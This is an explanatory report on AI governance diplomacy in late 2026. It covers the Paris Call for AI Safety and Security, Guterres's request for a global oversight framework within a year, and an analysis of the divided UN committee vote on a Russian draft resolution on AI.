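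France led another effort in November, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call is not binding and covers no frontier AI state, though some of the leading American companies made promises that their government did not.

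### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

On 23 November, Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The next day he described parts of the framework to the Security Council, as Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He repeated his July request for baselines and verification of frontier systems, and asked countries to agree on safeguards that match the risks. He also wanted the companies that build the systems to be accountable, as makers of aircraft and medicines are.

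Guterres asked governments to start negotiating a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. For frontier AI he asked only for a "multilateral framework", which could be as voluntary as the Global Digital Compact. He was due to leave office at the end of December, so his successor would have to pursue the deadline.

In the same debate, Pakistan asked for guardrails to curb an AI arms race and insisted that decisions on nuclear weapons remain under human control, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). This is consistent with its warning about gatekeeping, because a limit on military uses would not stop a civilian company from training a model.

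### The November vote on the Russian draft

The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions and includes every member state, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance in late November. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN press release quoted in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported 42 abstentions. The press release is dated 25 November, but Kommersant had the news online while it was still 24 November in New York.

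Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua sponsored the draft with Russia. Its 13 paragraphs affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI for development, and support the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. They also call for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, described AI as a technology for everyone. According to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti, the sponsors stressed that AI should not be the monopoly of a few states or companies, and wanted wider access for developing countries. The draft sets no limit on training, selling or using AI.

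Opponents mostly objected to the procedure and the wording:

- The United States argued that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Britain pointed out that the text lacked consensus.
- Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before talks there had begun. That was probably the coming review of the Global Digital Compact.
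- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay also voted against it. If all 27 EU members did the same, these governments account for 36 of the 57 votes.

The result is weak evidence of who would accept a binding limit. Norway, which had called for control of frontier models in September, voted against the draft. Russia wrote the draft but wants each state to decide for itself how to control AI. Because the text contained no limits, a delegate who wanted strict ones could vote no and a delegate who wanted none could vote yes. Voting yes was also easy, since the resolution would not oblige any government to change its laws or spend money.

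The vote is better evidence of how united developing countries are. The committee approved a text on trade and development the same day, and both results can be compared with the February vote.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing the scientific panel, February | 117 | 2 | 2 | 72 |
| Trade and development, November | 134 | 3 | 47 | 9 |
| Russian draft on AI, November | 79 | 57 | 47 | 10 |

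At least 55 governments that supported the trade text did not support the one on AI. The G77 has more than 130 members, and at most 77 of the 79 votes in favour came from them, because Russia and Belarus do not belong to the group. More than 50 members therefore did not vote for a draft that repeated many of the group's own requests. Some may have been reluctant to back Russia, and others may not have wanted to divide the Assembly over two new institutions that they had helped to create by consensus. Mexico voted for the text but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue.

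The full General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. Because the same states vote in both places, texts that pass in committee usually pass in the Assembly too.

Zambia, which had led the compact negotiations with Sweden, said it abstained because nobody had secured the money for developing and least developed countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue, scheduled for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, according to the UN's page on the event. The G77 had asked about travel money in April, and seven months later the answer had not satisfied Zambia, one of its poorer members. If sending one official cost 5,000 dollars, bringing two from each of 40 countries would cost 400,000 dollars, less than 0.02 percent of the 3 billion that Guterres wanted for the Global Fund. Governments that cannot rely on such a small sum have good reason to doubt larger promises.
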